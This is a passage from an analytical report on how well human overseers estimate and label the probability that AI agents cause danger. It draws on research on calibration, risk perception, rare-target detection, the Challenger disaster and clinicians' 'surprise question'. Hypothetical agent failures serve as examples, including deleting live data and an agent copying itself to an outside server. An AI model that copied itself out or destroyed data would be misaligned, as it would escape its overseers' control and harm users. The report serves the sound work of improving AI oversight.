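where p is the stated probability and p̂ the corrected one. A γ above 1 makes answers more extreme, a γ below 1 makes them less extreme, and δ moves them all up or down. In the simplest version δ is 1, which leaves 50% unchanged and pushes other answers away from it. That would be a mistake here: with γ = 3, an average of 40% would fall to 23%, although all three overseers had found evidence of danger. Setting δ to 16 makes the base rate of 20% the fixed point, and the formula then gives the correct 83%.

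Han and Budescu report that a γ above 1 usually worked best for the tournament's pooled forecasts, and that those from experts needed less adjustment than those from other people. A single noisy overseer's forecasts would normally need a γ below 1.

The values of γ and δ should come from earlier cases with known outcomes. In an example from Han and Budescu, recalibrating an economist's inflation forecast with γ = 0.62 improved its score on a version of the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.062. But they chose that value after inflation was known, so this improvement is the most that recalibration could have achieved.

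If all three overseers had instead seen only the credential error, the right answer would be 40%, and raising it to 83% would be a serious mistake. The three numbers are the same as before, so nobody can choose the right formula without knowing what each overseer saw.

Shared errors similarly limit the benefit of pooling. If each overseer's answer is typically off by 15 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of three answers is typically off by about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of three is off by about 13, and the average of 1,000 is still off by about 12. Overseers who read the same log under the same guidelines probably share many errors, including any caused by information missing from the log.

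The area forecasts in St. Louis were too low by nine points on average, so averaging them with forecasts from more forecasters of the same kind wouldn't have fixed them. Recalibration could have helped because the error was fairly consistent, but only after someone had compared the forecasts with the rain gauge readings.

### Knowing which questions are predictable

People can be poor at predicting outcomes and still know when their predictions are worth trusting. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) created 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and put them to experts in the relevant subfields and to 15 AI models. Both the experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

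The experts got only about 20% of the answers right, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave. However, the models' accuracy rose with the *experts'* ratings, which suggests the experts had recognised something about the questions themselves.

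Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration, but this report would call it discrimination. A rating of 5 isn't a probability, so an expert who gave it might have felt 80% or 99% sure. Part of the pattern may come from the format, since a multiple-choice question is easier to guess than a numerical one. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their own predictions better.

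If accuracy was at least 5% at every rating, no more than about a fifth of the experts' answers can have had the top predictability rating, because a larger share would have raised their overall accuracy above 20%. Overseers might likewise be reliable on a small set of runs and close to guessing on the rest. A developer could ask them to rate how predictable each run is, then check whether their labels are more accurate on the runs they rate as easy to predict.

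### What an AI overseer can learn from

Weather forecasters learn the result within a day or two, see many similar cases, and forecast events that are neither very rare nor almost certain. An overseer of AI agents could, in principle, also learn results quickly. A hundred tool calls may take only minutes, so the overseer could see how one run ended before judging the next.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people should expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all earlier cases when they make each judgement. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the cases as independent. That assumption is hard to justify for runs of the same model.

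Suppose a new model reaches danger in either 5% or 25% of its runs, and the overseer thinks the two rates equally likely. The overseer should then estimate a 15% chance of danger for the first run. Without seeing any outcomes, the overseer has no reason to change that estimate, even though the actual rate is about 5% or 25%. After seeing 20 runs, one of which ended in danger, the overseer should estimate about 6%. But if someone stops every run that the overseer predicts will reach danger, the overseer can't find out which of those predictions were false alarms.

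Recorded runs contain many similar cases. A developer can show overseers the first part of a finished run, ask them for the probability of failure, then reveal the ending. This would give overseers the kind of practice that weather forecasters get from their daily work.

Practice cases that warrant moderate probabilities are harder to supply. If one run in 1,000 ends in danger, an overseer who judges 50 runs a day will see about one such run every 20 working days. A developer can add dangerous runs to the practice set, but this teaches overseers the wrong base rate. If danger occurs in 20% of practice runs and 1% of live ones, evidence that justifies an answer of 50% in practice justifies only about 4% in live use.

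Practice on one kind of question may also fail to improve calibration on another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give calibrated probabilities and found that the skill transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An overseer who has learned to judge how likely an AI system is to delete a database may therefore be badly calibrated about how likely it is to leak files, so a developer would need to test the two separately.

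## Rare and frightening events

Unlike weather forecasters, overseers working with α at 1% or less have to judge events they may never have seen. They rely instead on news stories, how a technology makes them feel, figures in reports, and their memory of runs in which nothing happened. The resulting errors include both overestimates and underestimates.

### Tornadoes and diabetes

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested what people know about 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, were given pairs of causes and said which killed more people and how many times more. They could generally pick the right cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they estimated the ratios poorly, and the median student was off by a factor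 of about 22. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes.

In another experiment, people estimated the yearly deaths directly. One group first learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other learned that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives each group's average as a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

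| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by the vehicle group | Estimate by the electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

People overestimated most of the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. But they also underestimated some small probabilities. Diabetes killed only about one American in 5,000 each year, and both groups put that risk much too low. The first group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. For the second group, the threshold was roughly 250.

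One explanation from Lichtenstein and colleagues is *anchoring*, in which people start from a typical value and adjust it too little. If overseers do the same, their error near α will depend on the other cases they judge. An overseer who mostly sees runs with a 5% risk would overestimate the risk of a 0.1% run, and one who mostly sees runs with a 0.001% risk would underestimate it.

People thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many people as lightning, when the true figures were almost equal. Memory can probably explain this error, though anchoring can't. In 184 days of issues, the local newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, one from lightning and none from diabetes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up with two newspapers on opposite coasts. With the true frequency held constant, people's estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85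 with the number of deaths each paper reported. The papers may have shaped these beliefs, though editors may also print what readers already think is important.

Warning people about the problem didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that memorable and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. This group did no better than people who got no warning. In a second test, people saw earlier answers, learned that all of them were badly wrong, and tried to improve them. On average, 54% of people who also got an explanation of the bias came closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

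Overseers who have read about PocketOS will therefore probably overestimate the risk of deleted databases relative to failures that never make the news, such as an agent slowly filling a database with wrong entries. Telling them to ignore the story is unlikely to fix this. Counts of each kind of failure would give them a better starting point.

### Feeling sure

Overseers sometimes give a failure a small probability because they feel certain it won't happen. An overseer who is sure that an agent is harmless and answers no at α = 1% may never have thought about how it could fail.

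Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that their answer was right.

| Odds of being right | Correct answers if calibrated | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.9999% | 90% |

People who put their chance of error at about 1% were wrong 27% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds helped only a little. Afterwards, when people gave odds of at least 50 to 1, they were right 83% of the time, whereas well-calibrated people would have been right at least 98% of the time. People were just as overconfident about general knowledge as about causes of death, even though questions about causes of death may be unusually misleading.

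An incomplete list of possible failures can increase this false certainty. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% to include the missing causes, but it was only double the first group's. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. An overseer with a checklist of five ways an agent could cause danger might likewise underestimate the probability of a sixth.

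### Dread

Slovic and colleagues report that nuclear power evoked more dread than almost any other technology. Its opponents expected a reactor accident within their lifetimes that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Medical X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people didn't dread them and often underestimated their risks. The difference may come from nuclear power's association with weapons, which makes its risks seem uncontrollable and catastrophic.

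People's attitudes to a hazard also depend on whether it is familiar, whether they chose to face it, and whether it threatens future generations. Slovic later grouped such qualities under two main headings, dread and unfamiliarity.

Opponents of nuclear power thought it was dangerous and also that its benefits were small. Both opinions could be correct, but people may also judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general good or bad feeling about it. Psychologists call this the *affect heuristic*.

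This research predicts that overseers will make different errors about different dangers from AI agents. An agent copying itself to an outside server is unfamiliar and sounds hard to control, while an overwritten file is a nuisance most office workers have experienced. If each event has a probability of 0.5% and α is 1%, more overseers should wrongly answer yes about the first. People who use a coding agent every day may grow used to it, as they have to X-rays, and underestimate what it can do.

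This prediction is less certain than the one about memorable events, because nobody knew the true probability of a reactor disaster. Slovic and colleagues don't conclude that either side of the nuclear debate was right. They point out that vivid images can exaggerate the public's fears and that experts may fail to imagine how a system could break down.

Surveys of how worried people are about AI can't show whether fear affects overseers' probability estimates, because a worried answer may reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. In a proper test, overseers would estimate the probability of two dangers with the same known frequency, one frightening and one dull.

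### A risk report and 500 quiet runs

If pausing an agent costs $3 and letting it continue carries a 10% chance of losing $32, pausing is slightly cheaper, because continuing costs $3.20 on average. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) discuss a gamble with the same numbers in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. Most people who read a description of the gamble take the sure loss, but most people who learn about the options by pressing two buttons, each of which draws a random outcome, choose the gamble.

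People who read the odds choose as if the rare loss were more likely than it is, while people who learn them by sampling choose as if it were less likely. The difference may arise partly because small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who presses the risky button ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss. For events with a probability of 5% or less, the two groups' choices differ by a modest average of 13 percentage points.

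Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of failing on each run. One overseer reads this figure in a risk report, and another watches 500 runs without a failure, which happens 37% of the time. Those runs put the 95% upper bound on the risk at about 0.6%, which is good evidence for answering "no" when the threshold α is 1%. When α is 0.1%, the correct answer is "yes", and the 500 runs can't rule it out. But the second overseer will probably feel that the agent is equally safe whichever threshold is used.

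The reader has an easier job, because the report gives the probability and the reader only has to compare it with α. The experiments concern choices, and someone who gives a rare loss too much weight when choosing can still copy a probability correctly. Overweighting could do harm if the overseer treats "yes" as a request to pause the agent, or has to adjust the report's figure because it covers a different version of the agent.

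### Dangerous runs that annotators miss

Someone who watches 500 runs may also overlook the one that failed. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target in an image, such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% when targets appeared in 1%.

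Later studies repeatedly found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where at most 10% of the images contained one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the problem also affects radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for hazards.

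Difficulty seeing rare targets isn't the main reason people miss them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. They may also stop searching sooner. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead.

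Demanding more evidence can be reasonable when danger is rare. Suppose a log contains a sign that is ten times as likely in a dangerous run as in a safe one. If half of all runs are dangerous, the probability that this run is dangerous is 91%. If only 1% are, the probability is 9%, and an overseer who has to say whether the run is dangerous can reasonably say no. An overseer who has to say whether the probability of danger is at least 1% should still say yes.

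Feedback can make people miss rare targets more often. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which people missed more of the hazards when these were rare, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Such feedback teaches people that targets are rare. In some categorization tasks without feedback, people instead begin to count borderline items as members of a category that has become rare. Annotators who rarely see danger and get no feedback might therefore start to label harmless oddities as dangerous.

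If 100 out of 10,000 logs contain a dangerous action and annotators miss 30 of them, the recorded base rate will be 0.7% instead of 1%. With α at 0.8%, that error would change the answer for an average run. A second annotator who also misses 30% would reduce the misses to nine if the two annotators' errors were unrelated, but both may miss a dangerous action that looks like routine work.

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy was to insert short blocks in which targets were common and people got feedback, and to give no feedback otherwise. It also increased false alarms. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images was no better than having two people screen each case.

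Adding dangerous runs can therefore help annotators who record outcomes, even though it misleads overseers who estimate probabilities. The experiments used images, so the miss rates may not apply to text. Annotators can search a text log for the word "delete", but only if they have already thought of that danger.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the accident for the Rogers Commission. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

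NASA had relevant base rates. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Having people aboard was a reason to want a low risk, but it did not show that the risk was low. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

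Feynman estimated the risk from the main engines by counting failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Managers claimed the risk was 1 in 100,000.

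No one could tell from the shuttle's flight record before the loss of *Challenger*, on the 25th flight, whose estimate of the risk was right. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. Even with a risk of 1 in 10, the chance is 8%.

Near misses were more informative. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Officials treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was harmless. They also spoke of "a safety factor of three", because an experiment had suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied.

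NASA later recalculated the risk. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays the results from the newspaper *Florida Today*. The 2009 figure comes from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues).

| Source | Risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before the accident | 0.001% |
| Engineers before the accident | About 1% |
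| NASA in retrospect, flights 1 to 9 | 11% |
| NASA in retrospect, flights 10 to 25 | 10% |
| NASA in 2009 | 1.2% (range 0.8% to 1.7%) |
| Two losses in 135 flights | 1.5% |

If the managers had been right, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the overall record well, but the retrospective estimate for the flights they were judging is ten times higher. At α = 5%, both engineers and managers would have wrongly answered no for all of the first 25 flights. At α = 1%, even the 2009 analysis gives no clear answer, because its range includes 1%.

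The retrospective figures are also estimates. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. If the estimates were right, one loss or none would happen about 25% of the time, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms them. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over those flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, after accidents had revealed those causes.

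Formal analysis didn't immediately remove the optimism. Williams, Ross and Nieberding show in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that studies made a dozen years after the first launch still estimated risks several times lower than retrospective analyses did. They attribute the gap largely to the omission of human causes of failure, the same kind of mistake as forgetting the missing branches of the car diagram.

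A frightening estimate can also lead people to stop estimating. Jones describes an analysis that gave the Apollo moon programme a less than 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared the effect of such numbers and stopped the risk assessments. Apollo then lost no crew in space, which seemed to show that the analysis had been far too pessimistic. Jones credits the success partly to people working intensely because they knew the danger, and argues that abandoning risk analysis let NASA build a much riskier shuttle.

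Overseers of AI agents can use near misses too. Suppose that none of 500 runs deleted live data, but that in 20 of them (4%) a permission check blocked an attempt to do so. If the check fails 5% of the time, the risk is about 0.2% per run (4% × 5%). That exceeds a threshold of α = 0.1%, even though every run ended safely.

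## Yes-or-no answers at a probability threshold

An overseer who judges a risk correctly can still record the wrong label by answering a different question. When asked whether the probability of danger is at least α, the overseer may instead decide whether the risk is acceptable or whether someone should stop the system. The fourth premise behind human labels is that a yes means only that the overseer judges the probability to be at least α.

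### Probable, acceptable or worth stopping

Suppose α is 10% and danger means an agent deletes live customer data within its next 100 tool calls. The three questions can then have different answers in the same situation.

| Situation | Is the risk at least 10%? | Is it acceptable? | Should someone stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% risk, with a fresh backup | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3% risk, with no backup | No | No | Yes |
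| 15% risk, with no backup, but stopping now would corrupt the data | Yes | No | No |

Repeated runs can settle the first column. The second depends on what the customers would lose and what the work is worth, so reasonable people could fill it in differently. The third also depends on what happens to the data if the agent stops halfway.

Overseers are likely to confuse these questions when they have something to lose. A manager may blame an annotator for missing a deletion but hardly notice a false alarm. Suppose the annotator therefore feels that a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

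| Answer | Cost if danger follows | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at a 1% risk | Average cost at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| No | 49 | 0 | 0.49 | 2.45 |

At a 5% risk, yes is the cheaper answer for this overseer, although the correct label at α = 10% is no. In general, yes becomes cheaper once the risk passes

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

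which is 1/50, or 2%, here. Only an overseer with a cost ratio of 9 to 1 would switch at 10%, which is the ratio that the threshold bet creates with money. Someone who thinks a missed danger is only four times as bad as a false alarm would switch at 20%, and would wrongly answer no at 15%.

This caution can make many labels wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 situations, 700 have a risk below 2%, 200 have a risk between 2% and 10%, and 100 have a higher risk. The cautious overseer answers yes for 300 of them, and 200 of those answers are wrong. A monitor trained on these labels would raise three times as many alarms as its developer intended. The developer may also have set α at 10% because missed dangers do a lot of harm, in which case the overseer's caution adjusts for that harm a second time.

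### Would you be surprised if this patient died?

To find patients who may need palliative care, doctors widely use a question similar to the one for overseers. This *surprise question* is, "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next 12 months?" It has a defined event and a fixed horizon, but no numerical threshold. A "no" flags the patient, so it corresponds to an overseer's "yes".

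It isn't obvious what probability "not surprised" implies. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* that the question is meant to make doctors consider whether death is possible, not whether it is likely. On that reading, a doctor might be unsurprised by a death with a 10% probability.

General practitioners seem to use a much higher threshold. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) gave 250 general practitioners in six European countries descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients. For each patient, the doctors answered the surprise question and then estimated the probability of death within 12 months. The estimate above which a doctor would never be surprised by a patient's death averaged 49.8%.

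Individual thresholds varied widely around the average. A quarter of the doctors had a threshold of 30% or lower, and another quarter had one of 65% or higher. The mean was 41% in the Netherlands and 57% in Italy, although recruitment differed between countries and the samples may not be representative. Two doctors who both put a patient's risk at 45% could therefore give opposite answers.

Many doctors didn't have a single threshold. Only 45% switched cleanly from "surprised" to "not surprised" as their own estimates rose. The rest went back and forth, so a doctor might be unsurprised by a death they gave a 30% chance but surprised by another they gave 50%. The range over which answers wavered averaged 17 percentage points across all the doctors, or about 31 points among those who wavered. Doctors gave their estimate and their "surprised" or "not surprised" answer for each patient in the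 same sitting, which should have made it easy to be consistent.

White and colleagues suggest that the answers may partly reflect how willing a doctor is to refer patients to palliative care. That would violate the fourth premise, because the doctor would be answering a question about what to do. The study doesn't show that this is the cause. Doctors might also have wavered because "surprised" is vague or because their probability estimates were rough.

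For the doctors whose answers switched at a clear threshold, a researcher could translate "not surprised" into a probability. A developer could do the same with overseers by asking them for both a yes-or-no answer and a number on a sample of runs. If α is 10% but an overseer says yes to everything above 2%, the developer will see the discrepancy.

### What the answers predict

Gupta and colleagues combined results for 68,829 patients in 56 groups. Doctors or nurses had said whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set period. They answered "not surprised" for 69% of the patients who died in that period and "surprised" for 69% of those who survived. Of the patients with a "not surprised" answer, 40% died, compared with 11% of those with a "surprised" answer.

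If the answers were correct for a threshold α, the death rate would be at least α after "not surprised" and below α after "surprised". The pooled death rates therefore fit any α between 11% and 40%, but not the 50% that general practitioners seemed to use. Either the clinicians in these studies answered "not surprised" at probabilities below 50%, or they overestimated the risk. We can't tell which from the outcomes, because most of the clinicians never gave a number.

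The death rate after each answer also varied with the study's overall death rate. In the studies where fewer than 14% of patients died, the death rate was 22% after "not surprised" and 4% after "surprised". Where more than 23% died, the rates were 58% and 20%. This could happen even if all the clinicians used the same threshold, because in a sicker population more of the patients above any threshold are far above it. Either way, a developer can't assume that the failure rate after a "yes" in one deployment will apply to another.

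At low thresholds, a reassuring answer offers limited protection. In one study of 6,122 emergency patients, about 12% died within 30 days when the answer was "not surprised" and about 1% when it was "surprised". The second group looks safe at α = 10%. At α = 0.1%, many of its patients must have been above the threshold, because the group's average risk was roughly ten times the threshold.

A second question can separate deaths that a doctor thinks possible from those a doctor thinks likely. It asks whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient were still alive after 12 months. Someone who thinks the chances are even should be surprised by neither outcome. Gupta and colleagues include a Dutch study of 379 cancer patients that used both questions:

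| Doctor's answers | Patients | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised by death | 191 | 8% |
| Surprised by neither death nor survival | 105 | 40% |
| Not surprised by death, but surprised by survival | 83 | 73% |

With the first question alone, the last two groups would have received the same answer, although one group's death rate was almost twice the other's. A yes at α = 10% has the same problem, because it covers every probability from 10% to 100%.

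### Disagreement about the patient or about the threshold

Two people who give opposite answers may disagree about the risk, or they may agree about it and use different thresholds. In *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, Yarnell, Jewell and colleagues (2021) asked 30 pairs of doctors the surprise question about 546 hospital patients in Ontario. Each pair was a senior doctor and a trainee looking after the same patients. The two doctors agreed about 406 patients, or 74%. Kappa was 0.46, or 0.54 after an adjustment for differences between the pairs.

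The senior doctors answered "not surprised" for about 67% of patients, and the trainees for about 58%. In 96 of the 140 cases where a pair disagreed, it was the senior doctor who gave that answer. After "not surprised", 49% of the senior doctors' patients died, compared with 54% of the trainees'. After "surprised", the figures were 14% and 17%. Because the senior doctors' patients had lower death rates after both answers, the senior doctors may have been answering "not surprised" at a lower probability of death, rather than recognising danger the trainees had missed.

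Both rates were lower for the senior doctors. This would happen if the two groups ranked patients about equally well but the senior doctors used a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold moves patients with intermediate risk from the "surprised" group, where they were the sickest, to the "not surprised" group, where they are the healthiest, so both rates fall. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and survival was unconfirmed for 24% of the patients.

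Emergency doctors show a similar pattern. *Accuracy of the “Surprise Question” in Predicting Long-Term Mortality Among Older Patients* reports that senior doctors answered "not surprised" for 91% of the patients who died within a year, compared with 70% for junior doctors. But the senior doctors correctly answered "surprised" for only 62% of survivors, compared with 70% for the juniors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two groups separated survivors from the patients who died about equally well, at 0.69 and 0.70. The senior doctors may have identified more of the deaths only because they were more willing to answer "not surprised". The sample was small, so this is also uncertain.

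Averaging several overseers' answers therefore mixes their thresholds as well as their estimates. If three overseers all correctly estimate a risk at 5%, but two of them answer yes to any risk of 2% or more, the majority label at α = 10% will be wrong.

Researchers can also introduce a threshold without meaning to. In *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty*, Pinardi, Umidi and colleagues (2026) asked a physician, a trainee and a nurse whether they would be surprised if each of 117 severely frail patients at an Italian hospital died within one month, and within three. Agreement among the three (kappa) was 0.475 for one month and 0.528 for three. For 46 patients, at least two of the three said they would not be surprised by death within a month, and 27 of those patients died in that time. Pinardi and colleagues treated these answers as predictions of death, counted the other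 19 as mistakes and concluded that staff were too pessimistic.

That conclusion assumes that "not surprised" is a prediction that the patient will die. If the staff meant that the risk was at least 10%, a death rate of 59% doesn't show that they were too pessimistic. The mistake would more likely be in the other group, where 13% of patients died within a month although most of the staff said they would be surprised. A developer who marks overseers wrong whenever they answer yes and no danger follows makes the same assumption.

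### Shorter horizons and explicit percentages

The pooled accuracy of the surprise question hardly changes with the horizon. According to Gupta and colleagues, clinicians had said they would not be surprised by 69% of the deaths in studies covering less than a year, 68% in studies covering one year, and 71% in studies covering more. But those studies involved different patients, so comparisons within the same group are more useful. The next table gives death rates for two such comparisons, calculated from the counts in Gupta and colleagues' review.

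| Cancer patients | Horizon | Share "not surprised" | Died after "not surprised" | Died after "surprised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 in South Korea | 7 days | 15% | 35% | 7% |
| | 21 days | 42% | 69% | 43% |
| | 42 days | 77% | 87% | 63% |
| 2,361 in Japan | 7 days | 39% | 30% | 4% |
| | 30 days | 78% | 58% | 10% |

Doctors in both countries flagged more patients when the horizon was longer, so they were taking it into account. In Japan, any threshold between 10% and 30% fits the death rates at both horizons. In South Korea, no single threshold fits, because the seven-day answers imply one between 7% and 35% and the 42-day answers imply one between 63% and 87%. The doctors may have required a higher probability of death before flagging a patient at the longer horizon, or they may have underestimated how fast the risk rises over time. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, because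 the figures come from groups as small as 20 and 30 patients.

Stating the threshold ought to help, but there is little evidence that it does. Kupf, Thanner and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice*, studied doctors in a German cancer department over three separate months. In the first month, the doctors answered the surprise question with a six-month horizon. Before the second, Kupf and colleagues replaced it with the question of whether the patient was more likely (">50%") to be alive than dead in six months. They also gave the doctors survival statistics for common cancers and taught them to start from those figures.

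The doctors answered correctly 72.6% of the time in the first month, 74.0% in the second and 84.3% in the third, after they had repeated the training. The new wording was already in use in the second month, when accuracy had hardly improved, so it probably wasn't the main cause of the later rise. In the third month the doctors also had to give a percentage, which may have made them think more carefully.

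When Kupf and colleagues turned those percentages, given in steps of ten, back into yes-or-no predictions of who would live, 83.1% were correct, about the same as the direct answers. But the percentages showed which predictions to trust. All 80 answers of 0% or 100% were right, while those from 40% to 60% were right only slightly more than half the time.

A percentage can also be compared with a threshold chosen later. If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, the patient is likely to live by a 50% threshold. The same estimate implies a 30% risk of death, so the answer at α = 10% is yes. The answer "likely to live" doesn't reveal this, because it covers every risk of death below 50%. Neither Kupf and colleagues' question nor the surprise question shows how well people would answer a direct question about a threshold of 10% or 1%.

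### How likely is "unlikely"?

Describing a probability in words doesn't solve the problem of an unstated threshold, because people can interpret the same words differently. In 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which later failed, had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy allegedly understood something more favourable.

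People disagree about what ordinary probability words mean. When researchers asked people what probability they would assign to "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Mellers and colleagues note that "unlikely" could mean 10% to one person and 40% to another. If the threshold α is 20%, a log marked "deletion unlikely" could therefore count as a yes or a no.

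The meaning of a phrase like "a good chance" also changes with the event it describes. Most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded more probable than "a good chance" of rain. In other studies that Mellers and colleagues cite, people's interpretations depended on how severe and how common the event was. An overseer might therefore call both a leaked password and a misnamed file "unlikely" but have different probabilities in mind.

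US intelligence agencies try to fix the meanings of seven phrases for likelihood by tying each to a range of probabilities. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5% to 20%. This removes much of the ambiguity, but a phrase can't be turned into a yes-or-no answer if the threshold α falls inside its range. If α is 10%, an analyst who means 6% and one who means 18% would both choose "very unlikely", although their yes-or-no answers should differ.

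### What rounding throws away

Some intelligence officials object that exact percentages make an analyst's judgement look more rigorous than it is. If they are right, the difference between 12% and 17% is mostly noise, and replacing both with the same category should not make the forecasts less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this on more than 750,000 predictions from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They replaced each prediction with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores.

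Mellers and colleagues, who include Friedman, report how much worse the average score became with seven categories:

| Forecasters | Unequal categories, as in US intelligence | Equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The officials are nearly right about untrained people, whose finer distinctions added very little. Superforecasters lost much more without these distinctions, so their exact figures carried information. People who made the most useful distinctions tended to have training in probability and to update their forecasts often. Education and skill with numbers didn't predict how useful a person's distinctions were, which is encouraging for developers who want to train overseers.

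These percentages probably understate the harm that rounding does near a low threshold. Seven equal categories are each about 14 points wide, so every forecast below 14% becomes 7%. This changes a 12% forecast from a yes to a no at α = 10%, and a 0.2% forecast from a no to a yes at α = 1%. If the true risk was 0.2%, rounding it to 7% makes the yes-or-no answer wrong but worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.005.

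Friedman writes in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. They could reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance, even in international politics. This supports asking overseers for numbers when the threshold α is a few per cent. The support is weaker at α = 0.1%, where an overseer would have to distinguish one in 500 from one in 2,000.

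A yes-or-no label rounds the overseer's probability to one of two categories. Developers who record the probability instead can work out the label themselves and change the threshold α later without asking again. Overseers may still be tempted to answer whether the agent should be stopped rather than how likely it is to fail. For example, an overseer who believes the risk is 3% but wants the agent stopped can write 12% if they know that α is 10%. This is harder for an overseer who doesn't know α.

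### A limit set by somebody else

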